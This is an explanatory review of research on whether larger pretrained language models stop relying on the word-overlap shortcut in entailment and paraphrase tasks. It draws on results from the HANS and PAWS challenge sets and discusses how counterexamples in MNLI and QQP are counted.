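# Do larger language models drop shortcuts by learning from rare counterexamples?

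## The word-overlap shortcut and the tests that expose it

In machine learning, a shortcut is a rule that predicts the correct label for most training examples but isn't the rule the training set's makers intended. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) mentions an image classifier that recognized monkeys well in ordinary photographs but could mistake a monkey holding a guitar for a human, because guitars in its training photographs tended to appear with people. Models trained on language tasks also learn shortcuts, so they often score well on test questions that resemble their training data but fail on questions where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

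Larger models trained on more text appear to fail less often. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) argued in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that this is because such models generalize better from the few training examples whose labels contradict the shortcut. If so, a larger model still needs those counterexamples to learn the intended rule. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and used models with a few hundred million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Many of them study only the shortcut of judging the relation between two sentences by the words they share.

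### The task and the training data

Most of these experiments use natural language inference (NLI), also known by its older name, recognizing textual entailment. A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs one of three labels. If the premise is true, "entailment" means that the hypothesis must be true, and "contradiction" means that it must be false. "Neutral" covers everything else. "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him". "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". A person who says "I live in Carrollton" may or may not own a house there, so "I have a house in Carrollton" is neutral.

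The usual training set is the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus, or MNLI, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They took premises from ten kinds of English text, including fiction, government reports and telephone conversations. For each premise, a crowdworker wrote one hypothesis that was definitely correct given the premise, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The three labels therefore have equal shares of the raw data. Because the crowdworkers had to invent sentences quickly and to order, the hypotheses can also reflect their writing habits.

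MNLI has 392,702 training pairs, all from five of its ten genres. It has two test sets, a "matched" set from the same five genres and a "mismatched" set from the other five. In-distribution accuracy means accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source as the training data. Always choosing the most common label would give 36.5% accuracy on the matched set.

Most models that do well on MNLI have been trained in two stages. The standard early example is *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which was first trained on unlabelled text from books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words). In this stage, called pretraining, the model learned to predict hidden tokens (words or pieces of words), which made up 15% of the text, and to predict whether one passage followed another in the source. Neither task requires people to label sentence pairs for entailment.

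The second stage, fine-tuning, starts from the pretrained parameters, adds one small output layer for the labels, and adjusts all the parameters on the labelled examples of a single task. This takes little computation compared with pretraining. Devlin and colleagues report that it takes an hour or less on one specialized processor for any of their tasks. They released BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, and BERT-large, with 340 million. On matched MNLI, BERT-base scored 84.6% and BERT-large 86.7%, compared with 82.1% for the best earlier system they list.

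### What word overlap gets wrong

The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A model can predict entailment correctly here by working out who paid whom, or by checking that every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. Swapping the two nouns in the premise gives "The actor was paid by the judge", which no longer entails the hypothesis. The premise still contains all the hypothesis's words, so a model that only checks for words will predict entailment again.

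Ordinary training does little to discourage this shortcut. In MNLI, pairs that fit the word-overlap rule outnumber those that contradict it by about eight to one, so a model that adopts the rule loses little accuracy. The matched test set has the same makeup as the training set, so accuracy on it cannot show whether a model uses the rule. McCoy and colleagues suspected that counterexamples to the rule are scarce in crowdworker-written NLI data generally, not just in one MNLI genre.

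They built a challenge set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to tell the two kinds of model apart. A challenge set is a test set that a model relying on a given shortcut is bound to fail. "Heuristic" is their word for a shortcut. HANS covers three versions of the word-overlap rule.

| Shortcut | Predict entailment when the hypothesis is... | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
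|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made entirely of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

Every complete grammatical unit in the premise is an unbroken run of words, and every such run uses only words from the premise, so the lexical-overlap rule includes the other two. But McCoy and colleagues kept the groups separate in their test, so no lexical-overlap example is also a subsequence case, and no subsequence example is also a constituent case.

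The sentences in HANS come from thirty templates, ten for each rule. One template is "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun] [verb]", and its hypothesis combines the second noun with the verb. It produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". For each rule, five templates yield pairs where the rule gives the right answer and five yield pairs where it gives the wrong one. Each template has 1,000 examples, for a total of 30,000.

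The HANS templates produce stilted English, but they allow tight control over the examples. McCoy and colleagues chose a vocabulary in which every noun is a plausible subject or object for the verbs, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it was absurd, such as a book reading a student. Some examples depend on how a particular verb behaves. For instance, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer". For these examples, they used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each of the relevant constructions, so unfamiliar verbs cannot explain a model's failures on them.

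MNLI has three labels, "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction". HANS merges the last two into "non-entailment" because the distinction between them was too often unclear. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the claim that the actor helped the judge could be labeled "neutral", because it may also be true, or "contradiction", because a listener would normally infer that it is false. To score a model trained on MNLI, McCoy and colleagues took its highest-scoring label and counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "non-entailment".

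Because half of the HANS examples support the shortcut and half contradict it, a model that always outputs "entailment" scores 50%, the same as random guessing. The overall score can therefore hide reliance on the shortcut, and accuracy on the contradicting half is the better measure when a study reports it. When a study reports only the total, that accuracy can be roughly estimated. If a model still gets nearly all the entailment examples right, a total of 60% means about 20% on the contradicting half, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

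### The 2019 results

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. Decomposable Attention (DA) matches up words between the two sentences without access to their order. ESIM reads each sentence as a sequence. SPINN receives a parse tree, a diagram of the sentence's grammatical structure, and uses it to combine phrases. Only BERT-base had the kind of pretraining described above. The table gives accuracy in percent. Its three right-hand columns cover only the half of HANS that contradicts the shortcut.

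| Model | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT-base | 84 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

Every model scored between 93% and 100% on the supporting half. Together, the results on the two halves are hard to explain unless the models followed something close to the word-overlap rule. A model that just had trouble with the template sentences would have spread its errors across both labels.

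BERT did better than the other models on two of the three rules, but its 16% is an average of very uneven results. It scored 39% on pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists". It scored 0% on passives, such as the pair about the actor and the judge, and 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

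Scores like these can vary widely between training runs of the same model, so any claim that one model resists the shortcut better than another needs several runs of each. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, changing only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. MNLI accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, but accuracy on the contradicting lexical-overlap examples ranged from 5% to 55%, and on subject-object exchanges from 0% to 66%. The contradicting lexical-overlap examples test word overlap most directly, although the other five parts of HANS were reasonably stable across runs.

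Even so, the basic finding has held up. Ravuru and Srivastava (*UNMASK*, 2026) searched automatically for shortcuts in BERT-base and a related model trained on MNLI, without specifying any in advance, and word overlap turned up again.

Human scores help show whether HANS is simply too hard. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on a sample of it, and three linguists who did not know the project averaged 97%. The crowdworkers' score is low compared with the 92% that workers from the same platform had reached on MNLI in an earlier study, even though the 76% excludes everyone who missed an easy control question. Some of the templates are known to mislead people. For example, readers of "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" sometimes say afterwards that Jerry played the violin.

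But the workers' errors followed a different pattern from the models'. The workers were right on 75% of the entailment examples and 77% of the non-entailment examples. People who judged by word overlap would have been nearly perfect on entailment and nearly always wrong on the rest. The workers may have used the shortcut on a few awkward templates, which the averages would not show, but it does not explain their answers overall.

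### Paraphrases: QQP and PAWS

Word overlap also misleads models in paraphrase identification, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The training set here is Quora Question Pairs (QQP), about 364,000 pairs of questions that users posted on Quora. Quora released the data to help developers find duplicate questions. *Learning to Understand What People Ask on the Internet* gives the example "Should I learn Python or Java first?", which matches a longer question asking which of the two languages to choose.

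The shortcut in QQP is to call two questions paraphrases if they contain the same words, in any order. This works for "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" and "Shanghai vs Bangkok?" but fails for "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". Only roughly a thousand pairs in QQP have identical words, and about 80% of those are paraphrases.

That second pair comes from PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling), the challenge set that Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built to fill the gap. Their program tagged each word in a real sentence by its part of speech, or by type if it was a name, and then rearranged the words so that an adjective, for example, could go only where an adjective was. A language model scored the rearrangements, and the program kept the best one if its log-likelihood, a measure of how natural the sentence is, was no more than 3.0 below the original's. Human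 annotators then corrected or rejected clumsy sentences, and five of them judged whether the sentences in each pair had the same meaning. Zhang and colleagues used only pairs on which at least four agreed.

PAWS has one version made from Wikipedia sentences and one from QQP questions. The QQP version, PAWS-QQP, is well suited to testing a model trained on QQP, and its evaluation set has 677 pairs. Swapping words usually changes the meaning, so only 31.3% of the pairs in PAWS-QQP are paraphrases. A model that always outputs "paraphrase" therefore scores about 31%, and one that always outputs "not a paraphrase" scores about 69%, so 50% is not an important reference point as it is on HANS.

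BERT-base, fine-tuned on QQP, scored 90.5% on QQP and 33.5% on PAWS-QQP. The five other models Zhang and colleagues tested scored between 29.0% and 38.9% on PAWS-QQP. All six PAWS-QQP scores are near what a model would get by calling almost every pair a paraphrase. PAWS-QQP has 677 pairs, so differences of two or three points between models could easily be noise.

PAWS is less artificial than HANS and harder to learn. Tu and colleagues found that its sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 for HANS, and have deeper grammatical structure. Swapping words can also change a question's meaning in more ways than thirty templates could cover.

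### Models or data?

Neither test shows why a model took the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues considered two explanations for the HANS results. The models might be built in a way that favours word matching, or MNLI might contain too little evidence against the shortcut. They leaned towards the second explanation but left open that both were true.

McCoy and colleagues' best argument concerns BERT. Yoav Goldberg had found earlier that BERT handles subject-verb agreement well, which requires telling a sentence's subject from its object. Yet it scored 0% on HANS examples that swapped subject and object. McCoy and colleagues thought it unlikely that a short round of fine-tuning had erased this knowledge. They thought it more likely that BERT could still make the distinction, but that MNLI had done too little to train it to use the distinction when judging entailment. BERT did very well on HANS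 once they added similar examples to its training data, which fits this explanation.

SPINN was trained on the same MNLI pairs as DA and ESIM but did somewhat better on the subsequence and constituent examples, so MNLI must contain some evidence against the shortcut that the right kind of model can use. The gap is small, however, and SPINN also predicted entailment slightly less often when entailment was correct. BERT may have outperformed the other three because it was pretrained on billions of words before it was trained on MNLI. McCoy and colleagues could not determine whether the pretraining or the architecture made the difference, or how many counterexamples a model needs before it stops using the shortcut.

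## How model size, pretraining data and longer training change reliance on word overlap

### Pretraining text and model size on HANS

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI from its pretrained parameters and, separately, from random ones. It scored 62.5% on HANS with pretrained parameters and 49.9%, which is no better than guessing, with random ones. The architecture was the same in both cases, so the gain came from pretraining.

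They also compared two sizes of BERT with two sizes of RoBERTa, a later model that has BERT's architecture but was pretrained on about 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16. They fine-tuned every model for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and kept the version with the best in-distribution accuracy. The table gives average accuracy over five runs, in percent. Standard deviations on HANS were 0.2 to 3.4 points.

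| Model | Pretraining text | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base from scratch | none | 67.9 | 49.9 |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5 | 62.5 |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4 | 74.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1 | 77.1 |

Going from base to large, which roughly triples the number of parameters, added 8.9 points on HANS for BERT but only 3.0 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on ten times more text, outscored BERT by 11.6 points at the base size and 5.7 at the large size. The extra text therefore helped more than the extra parameters, and RoBERTa-base outscored BERT-large with about a third of its parameters. Adding parameters helped less when the model already had more text, and adding text helped less when the model was already larger. However, RoBERTa's pretraining procedure also differed from BERT's in other ways, so the amount of text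 may not explain the whole gain.

The four pretrained models' scores differ by at most 4.6 points on MNLI but by up to 14.6 points on HANS. Even the best model, RoBERTa-large, is far from following the intended rule. It scored 77.1% on HANS, so if it got nearly all the supporting examples right, it got about 54% of the contradicting half right.

Scores also differ a lot between the three parts of HANS. RoBERTa-base scored 88.5% on lexical overlap, 70.0% on constituents and 63.9% on subsequences. BERT-base scored 75.8%, 59.1% and 52.7%, the last of which is close to guessing. Tu and colleagues think lexical overlap is easiest for both models because 85% of the MNLI counterexamples that resemble HANS are of this kind. In their results, RoBERTa's gain over BERT was fairly even across the three parts, at 12.7, 10.9 and 11.2 points, although they say its extra pretraining text helped mainly on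 lexical overlap.

### One epoch against six

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, tested the same models on the lexical-overlap third of HANS and reported its two halves separately. They fine-tuned each model six times, with different random seeds and learning rates, and measured it after one epoch ("early") and after six ("late"). To summarize how much a model relies on the shortcut, they defined a score called HEUR:

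HEUR = accuracy on pairs that fit the shortcut − accuracy on pairs that contradict it

HEUR is 100 for a model that always predicts entailment and 0 for a model that does equally well on both halves. The table gives medians over the six runs.

| Model | Epochs | MNLI | Fits shortcut | Contradicts shortcut | HEUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 93.7 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 18.5 |
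| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 63.5 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 89.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 21.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 18.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 7.2 |

(For RoBERTa-large after six epochs, Bandel and colleagues print a HEUR of 4.2, but the two accuracies beside it differ by 7.2.)

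The size effect is largest early on. After one epoch, RoBERTa-base got 9.7% of the contradicting pairs right and RoBERTa-large got 81.4%, although they were only 1.9 points apart on MNLI. Comparing the two models on MNLI alone would not have shown that RoBERTa-base was still following the shortcut almost all the time.

Training RoBERTa-base for five more epochs made up for most of this gap, bringing it to 76.8% on the contradicting pairs and a HEUR of 21.2, close to RoBERTa-large's results after one epoch. But RoBERTa-large also improved with longer training, and was still 15.6 points ahead after six epochs. Six epochs of RoBERTa-base also probably take more computation than one epoch of RoBERTa-large, which has only about three times as many parameters.

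A low HEUR is a sign of robustness only if accuracy is high on both the supporting and the contradicting pairs. After six epochs, BERT-base had a lower HEUR than RoBERTa-base, which suggests that it relied less on word overlap. But it got only 62.0% of the supporting pairs and 43.5% of the contradicting ones right, an average of about 53%, while RoBERTa-base averaged 87%. BERT-base no longer predicted entailment every time the words overlapped, but it hadn't learned to tell when entailment holds.

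The same problem affects the smaller versions of BERT. BERT-mini, with 11 million parameters, reached a HEUR of 28.4 after six epochs while averaging just under 50%. Size made almost no difference to average accuracy until the largest model. The five BERT models that Bandel and colleagues tested, from 4 million to 355 million parameters, averaged about 50%, 50%, 52%, 53% and 75%. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) likewise found that moving from BERT-tiny to BERT-medium did not improve generalization from MNLI to HANS, and that gains appeared only in larger models.

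BERT-base scored 75.8% on lexical overlap in Tu and colleagues' experiments, but only about 53% in Bandel and colleagues'. The most likely reason is that Bandel and colleagues stopped training after six epochs, while BERT-base was still improving. RoBERTa-base, which learned faster, scored about the same in both studies (88.5% and 87.4%).

### Why the improvement comes late

People usually fine-tune a model like BERT for three or four epochs, because in-distribution accuracy stops rising after that. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base for much longer. Its accuracy on MNLI and QQP levelled off around the third epoch, but accuracy on HANS and PAWS-QQP kept rising until around the tenth. They credit longer fine-tuning for the difference between their 62.5% on HANS and the 53.8% that McCoy and colleagues reported for the same model.

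They then looked at how the model handled counterexamples in MNLI itself, defined here as non-entailment pairs in which at least 80% of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. They measured the training loss, which approaches zero as the probability the model gives the correct label approaches one. The loss on counterexamples fell more slowly than the average loss and took more than 15 epochs to get close to zero. On held-out MNLI pairs, average accuracy stopped improving around epoch 5, but accuracy on the counterexamples among them improved until around epoch 10, which is about when accuracy on HANS stopped rising.

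This order makes sense given how training works. Each update changes the parameters to lower the loss on the current examples, and most examples with high word overlap fit the shortcut, so early on the model can reduce its loss a lot by linking overlap with entailment. Once it labels those pairs correctly with high confidence, they contribute little to the loss, and the counterexamples it still gets wrong make up more of the remaining loss. Further training then has more effect on the counterexamples, even though they are few.

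Accuracy on HANS and on MNLI's counterexamples rose at the same time, but this doesn't prove that the counterexamples caused the gain on HANS. BERT-base might have been getting better at using grammar in general, which would raise both. Distinguishing the two explanations requires changing the counterexamples in the training set and checking whether accuracy on HANS changes with them.

Tu and colleagues saw no sign in the accuracy curves that so many epochs caused overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and gets worse on new ones. The loss on held-out MNLI pairs increased, but accuracy stayed almost the same. They suggest that the model became less confident in its predictions but still ranked the correct label first.

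Later work with BERT-base also suggests that longer training helps. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) used the usual three epochs on MNLI, but reports that training for more than ten at the same learning rate significantly improved accuracy on HANS in every setting it tried. *Generalization in NLI* also found that models needed longer fine-tuning to generalize better to HANS, and that this hardly changed the larger models' accuracy on MNLI.

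Developers commonly stop training when in-distribution accuracy peaks, or keep the saved version of the model from that point. By that measure, versions from epoch 4 and epoch 10 look about equally good, so a developer could easily keep the one that relies more on the shortcut. Some published HANS scores may be low for this reason, and comparisons between models of different sizes depend on how long each one trained.

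### Paraphrases and reading comprehension

On PAWS-QQP, a larger model or more pretraining text hardly helped. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, after fine-tuning on QQP, BERT-base scored 36.1%, BERT-large 40.1%, RoBERTa-base 42.6% and RoBERTa-large 39.5%. RoBERTa-large's scores had a standard deviation of 4.8 points across runs, so it may not actually be worse than RoBERTa-base. Bandel and colleagues report that only 28.2% of the 677 test pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 72%, far more than any of these four models.

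BERT-base trained from scratch scored 40.6% on PAWS-QQP, more than the pretrained version, although it was almost eight points worse on QQP. Its higher score is probably accidental rather than a sign of better understanding, because most PAWS-QQP pairs are not paraphrases and a weak model that follows the shortcut less reliably will get more of them right.

Bandel and colleagues found similar results. After six epochs on QQP, RoBERTa-base got 21.9% of the contradicting PAWS-QQP pairs right and RoBERTa-large got 23.9%. But RoBERTa-large had the higher HEUR, 70.9 compared with 68.2, because it also did better on the pairs that fit the shortcut. Size made a bigger difference for ELECTRA, another pretrained model. The small, base and large versions got 10.6%, 35.1% and 42.0% of the contradicting pairs right. But ELECTRA-large still scored only 56.6% overall, worse than always answering "not a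 paraphrase".

Tu and colleagues attribute the contrast with HANS to the number of counterexamples a model needs. PAWS sentences are longer and more complex than those in HANS, and both BERT-base and RoBERTa-base became less accurate on PAWS-QQP as length and complexity increased. If a model needs more examples to learn each kind of counterexample in PAWS, the few in QQP may not be enough, however large the model is.

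Bandel and colleagues also tested reading comprehension, where the shortcut is to assume that a passage answers a question if the two share many words. They fine-tuned ELECTRA on SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, and tested it on 365 questions that crowdworkers had reworded so that nearly all their content words appeared in the passage. After one epoch, ELECTRA-small recognized 31.4% of the unanswerable questions, ELECTRA-base 53.7% and ELECTRA-large 71.4%. Five more epochs raised these figures by at most 1.2 points.

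On SQuAD 2.0, size helped a great deal, but longer training didn't. Ordinary accuracy also rose steeply with size, from 72.3% to 83.5% to 90.3%, so the larger ELECTRA models may simply have been better at reading comprehension in general, with no special resistance to shared words. On MNLI, by contrast, RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large did about equally well on ordinary examples and differed only on the contradicting pairs.

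### How large is the effect of size?

Tu et al. and Bandel et al. describe the effect of model size differently. When Tu et al. removed more and more counterexamples from MNLI, they found RoBERTa-large only "slightly more robust" than the other models. Bandel et al. interpret that study as finding a marginal effect of size and longer training, and say their own results show a "consistent and non marginal" effect.

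Much of this disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. The word "slightly" refers to how well a large model copes when counterexamples become scarcer. Bandel and colleagues always used the full training sets, so they did not test this. When Tu and colleagues used all of MNLI, they also found that larger models did better on HANS, by a wide margin for BERT.

The two studies still differ somewhat on RoBERTa. Going from base to large added 3.0 points on the whole of HANS in Tu and colleagues' study and, after six epochs, 8.6 points on lexical overlap in Bandel and colleagues' study. The choice of test may explain this difference. Bandel and colleagues' RoBERTa-large averaged 96% on lexical overlap. If Tu and colleagues' RoBERTa-large did as well there, its total of 77.1% implies an average of about 68% on the subsequence and constituent examples, compared with 67% for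 RoBERTa-base. In that case, almost all of the benefit of RoBERTa's extra size was on lexical overlap, the easiest third of HANS.

"Consistent" is also too strong for some of Bandel and colleagues' own results, since RoBERTa-large did no better than RoBERTa-base on PAWS-QQP by their measure. But the effect on lexical overlap is not marginal. The two studies agree that the likely cause is that larger models learn more from rare counterexamples. A test on improbable sentences led Bandel and colleagues to suspect that this ability comes from pretraining.

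### Models with more than a billion parameters

All the models in the HANS and PAWS comparisons above have fewer than 400 million parameters. More recent models are many times larger, but size alone has not removed the shortcut. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which have about eight and seven billion parameters, on 1,000 MNLI examples. The models scored 69.6% and 72.2% on HANS. They got over 99% of the supporting examples right but only 39.2% and 45.1% of the contradicting ones.

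Both totals are lower than RoBERTa-large's 77.1%, even though RoBERTa-large has only about a twentieth of the parameters. This isn't a fair test of size, because RoBERTa-large had nearly 400 times as many training examples and therefore far more counterexamples. But the results do show that a model with billions of parameters can still follow the shortcut on most contradicting pairs after a small amount of ordinary fine-tuning.

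With larger training sets, both large and small models can do very well on lexical overlap. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports that T5-11B (11 billion parameters) scored 98.95% on this part of HANS after training on SNLI, an older dataset collected similarly to MNLI. DeBERTa-v3-base, a far smaller model, scored 98.48% after training on MNLI. Scores this high leave almost no room for a larger model to do better. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites an earlier comparison in which RoBERTa and GPT-3 performed similarly on HANS after fine-tuning on MNLI, and concludes that scale may not be enough to overcome these shortcuts.

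Model families often differ in pretraining data and architecture as well as size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, instead compared seven sizes of one model, OPT, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same data. They fine-tuned each on as few as 16 examples from MNLI or from RTE, a smaller entailment dataset, and repeated this with ten different samples. They dropped MNLI's neutral pairs and tested the models on the lexical-overlap part of HANS.

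Larger models did better on HANS, but the size of the gain depended on how Mosbach and colleagues chose which saved version of each model to test. When they chose the version with the best HANS score, most runs of the three largest models trained on MNLI did at least as well on HANS as on MNLI. Choosing by in-distribution accuracy, which doesn't require HANS, gave a much weaker result. With that method, models trained on RTE averaged about 14 points higher on HANS at 13 billion parameters than at 125 million, but only about 9 points higher at 30 billion. The pattern for MNLI was similar. In a second model family, Pythia, the gain from 410 million to 12 billion parameters was about 9 points on the same measure.

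With more training examples, up to 128, the smallest OPT models improved on MNLI and RTE but stayed poor on HANS, while the larger ones improved on HANS as well. An earlier study found that RoBERTa-large relied more on shortcuts as its training set grew, and Mosbach and colleagues attribute the difference to that model's smaller size.

These results are evidence against the idea that larger models always need counterexamples. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, counted only 241 non-entailment pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, out of 391,722 MNLI training examples. A random sample of 16 will almost never include one, yet some of the large OPT models did well on HANS after training on such a sample. They must have come out of pretraining with a preference for the intended rule, or at least without a strong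 preference for word overlap.

But a sample of 16 does little to teach the shortcut either. Zhang and Pavlick counted 2,139 entailment pairs with full overlap, so most samples would contain none. Fine-tuning on all of MNLI, by contrast, shows a model thousands of pairs that reward the shortcut. The best OPT results also depended on using HANS to choose among saved versions, so information about the contradicting pairs still influenced which version was chosen.

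## What counts as a counterexample, and what the explanation claims

To test whether larger models learn more from rare counterexamples, researchers must first decide which training examples are counterexamples. They have done this in different ways, and their counts for MNLI range from a few hundred to more than 80,000.

### Counting pairs with full overlap

A shortcut assigns the same label to every input that meets some condition. For word overlap, the condition is that every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, and the label is entailment. A counterexample meets the condition but has a different correct label. A training example that is a counterexample to one shortcut may fit another.

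McCoy and colleagues searched the MNLI training set for pairs that fit or contradict each of their three rules.

| Shortcut | Pairs that fit | Pairs that contradict | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 8 to 1 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 18 to 1 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 17 to 1 |

Each row includes the rows below it, but HANS has three separate groups. Subtracting to match those groups gives 189 counterexamples for lexical overlap alone, 14 for subsequences that are not constituents, and 58 for constituents. In Tu and colleagues' results, accuracy on the three parts of HANS follows the same order as these counts, as expected if models learn from counterexamples. But three groups are too few to establish a pattern, and some of the subsequence templates are hard for people too.

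Only 2,419 pairs in the MNLI training set (0.6%) have full overlap, and the shortcut fits most of them. For pairs without full overlap, a model can at most use a graded version of the rule, in which more overlap makes entailment more likely.

Tu and colleagues counted 727 non-entailment pairs in MNLI whose hypothesis words all occur in the premise, and classified 85% of them as lexical overlap. They describe the same condition as McCoy and colleagues but found nearly three times as many pairs, and they don't explain the difference. Zhang and Pavlick later counted 241.

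Small choices in the counting program could produce gaps like this. For example, if the premise is "He didn't leave" and the hypothesis is "He did leave", the program finds every hypothesis word in the premise only if it splits "didn't" into "did" and "n't". The way it handles capital letters, punctuation and repeated words can also change the count.

Tu and colleagues also give two figures for QQP. They count 247 non-paraphrase pairs with the same bag of words (the same words in any order), but elsewhere they remove 228 non-paraphrase pairs with 100% overlap. Two questions with the same words always overlap completely, so the second figure should be at least as large as the first. Something other than the definition, such as how they prepared the text, must have changed between the two counts.

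For MNLI, even the highest of these counts is under 0.2% of the training pairs.

### Counting pairs with partial overlap

Full overlap is a strict condition, and most studies also use a looser one. Tu and colleagues measured overlap as the percentage of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise. They used a threshold of 80% to track BERT-base's progress during training, but for their removal experiment they ranked the non-entailment pairs by overlap and deleted those with the highest overlap first. Most pretrained models had fallen to near chance on HANS once 6.4% of the training data had been removed, which is about 25,000 pairs, of which at most 727 can have had full overlap.

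A lower threshold adds pairs of a different kind. "The man is awake now" contradicts the premise "The man is asleep now" and passes the 80% test because four of its five words appear in the premise. The contradiction comes entirely from the one new word, so a model can get this pair right by comparing "awake" with "asleep". That comparison doesn't train it to work out who did what to whom, which is what HANS mostly tests.

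Pairs like this are probably common. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) found that in SNLI, words with opposite meanings were more typical of contradiction pairs than of entailment pairs. The difference was larger among pairs with high overlap.

Studies also disagree about what to divide by. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* divides the number of overlapping words by the total number of words. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, use the Jaccard index. The two measures that matter most here are:

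Tu and colleagues' overlap = hypothesis words found in the premise ÷ all hypothesis words

Jaccard index = distinct words found in both sentences ÷ distinct words found in either

Tu and colleagues' measure and the Jaccard index can give very different results when the premise is long. McCoy and colleagues list some counterexamples from MNLI, one of which pairs "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" with "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". Both measures give this pair the maximum score. In another, the premise describes a woman's annoyance at a column arguing that liberal education reform has been an unmitigated failure, and the hypothesis states that the reform has been an unmitigated failure. All the hypothesis's words are in the premise, so Tu and colleagues' measure gives 100%. The Jaccard index is only about 0.31, because the premise has many other words. That is close to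 the average of 0.33 for MNLI's entailment pairs, even though this pair contradicts all three of McCoy and colleagues' rules.

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues also count entailment pairs with low overlap as exceptions, because if high overlap goes with entailment, low overlap goes with non-entailment. HANS has no such pairs, since all its hypotheses overlap fully with their premises. A model could therefore get much better at these exceptions without scoring any higher on HANS.

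### Counterexamples that a second shortcut can explain

Even a pair with full overlap may do little to discourage the shortcut. Of McCoy and colleagues' 261 counterexamples to lexical overlap, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these by learning to predict contradiction whenever only the premise is negated, while still predicting entailment for every other pair with full overlap.

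Such a model would get most or all of the 133 pairs right but still fail the contradicting half of HANS, because HANS has no template built on "not". Without those 133 pairs, 128 counterexamples remain, and the pairs that fit the shortcut outnumber them by about 17 to 1.

By the definition above, the 133 pairs are still counterexamples, because they meet the condition and entailment is the wrong label. But if the easiest way for a model to fit a counterexample is to learn a narrow exception, the rest of the shortcut stays in place. A count of counterexamples is therefore better treated as an upper limit on the evidence against a shortcut. This applies to Tu and colleagues' 727 pairs too, since their definition doesn't exclude negation.

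McCoy and colleagues thought the counterexamples that no other simple rule explains were probably too rare to stop a model from learning the shortcut. Tu and colleagues' explanation requires these rare counterexamples to be enough for pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning goes on long enough.

### Finding counterexamples without naming the shortcut

Researchers can count counterexamples in these ways only if they already suspect the shortcut. Other methods identify training examples that are unusually difficult for a model, on the assumption that many of them contradict whatever shortcuts the model has learned.

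Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues used forgetting to find likely counterexamples. They call an example "forgettable" if a model labels it correctly during training and wrongly later, or never labels it correctly. Forgetting happens because an update that helps with some examples can undo what the model had learned about others. If most examples fit a shortcut, the model is likely to forget the exceptions.

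The size of the forgettable set depends heavily on the model. On MNLI, a small model that ignores word order had 63,390 forgettable examples, a small model that reads the words in sequence had 46,740, and BERT-base had 17,748. A model given only seven features, including word overlap, had about 200,000, or half the training set.

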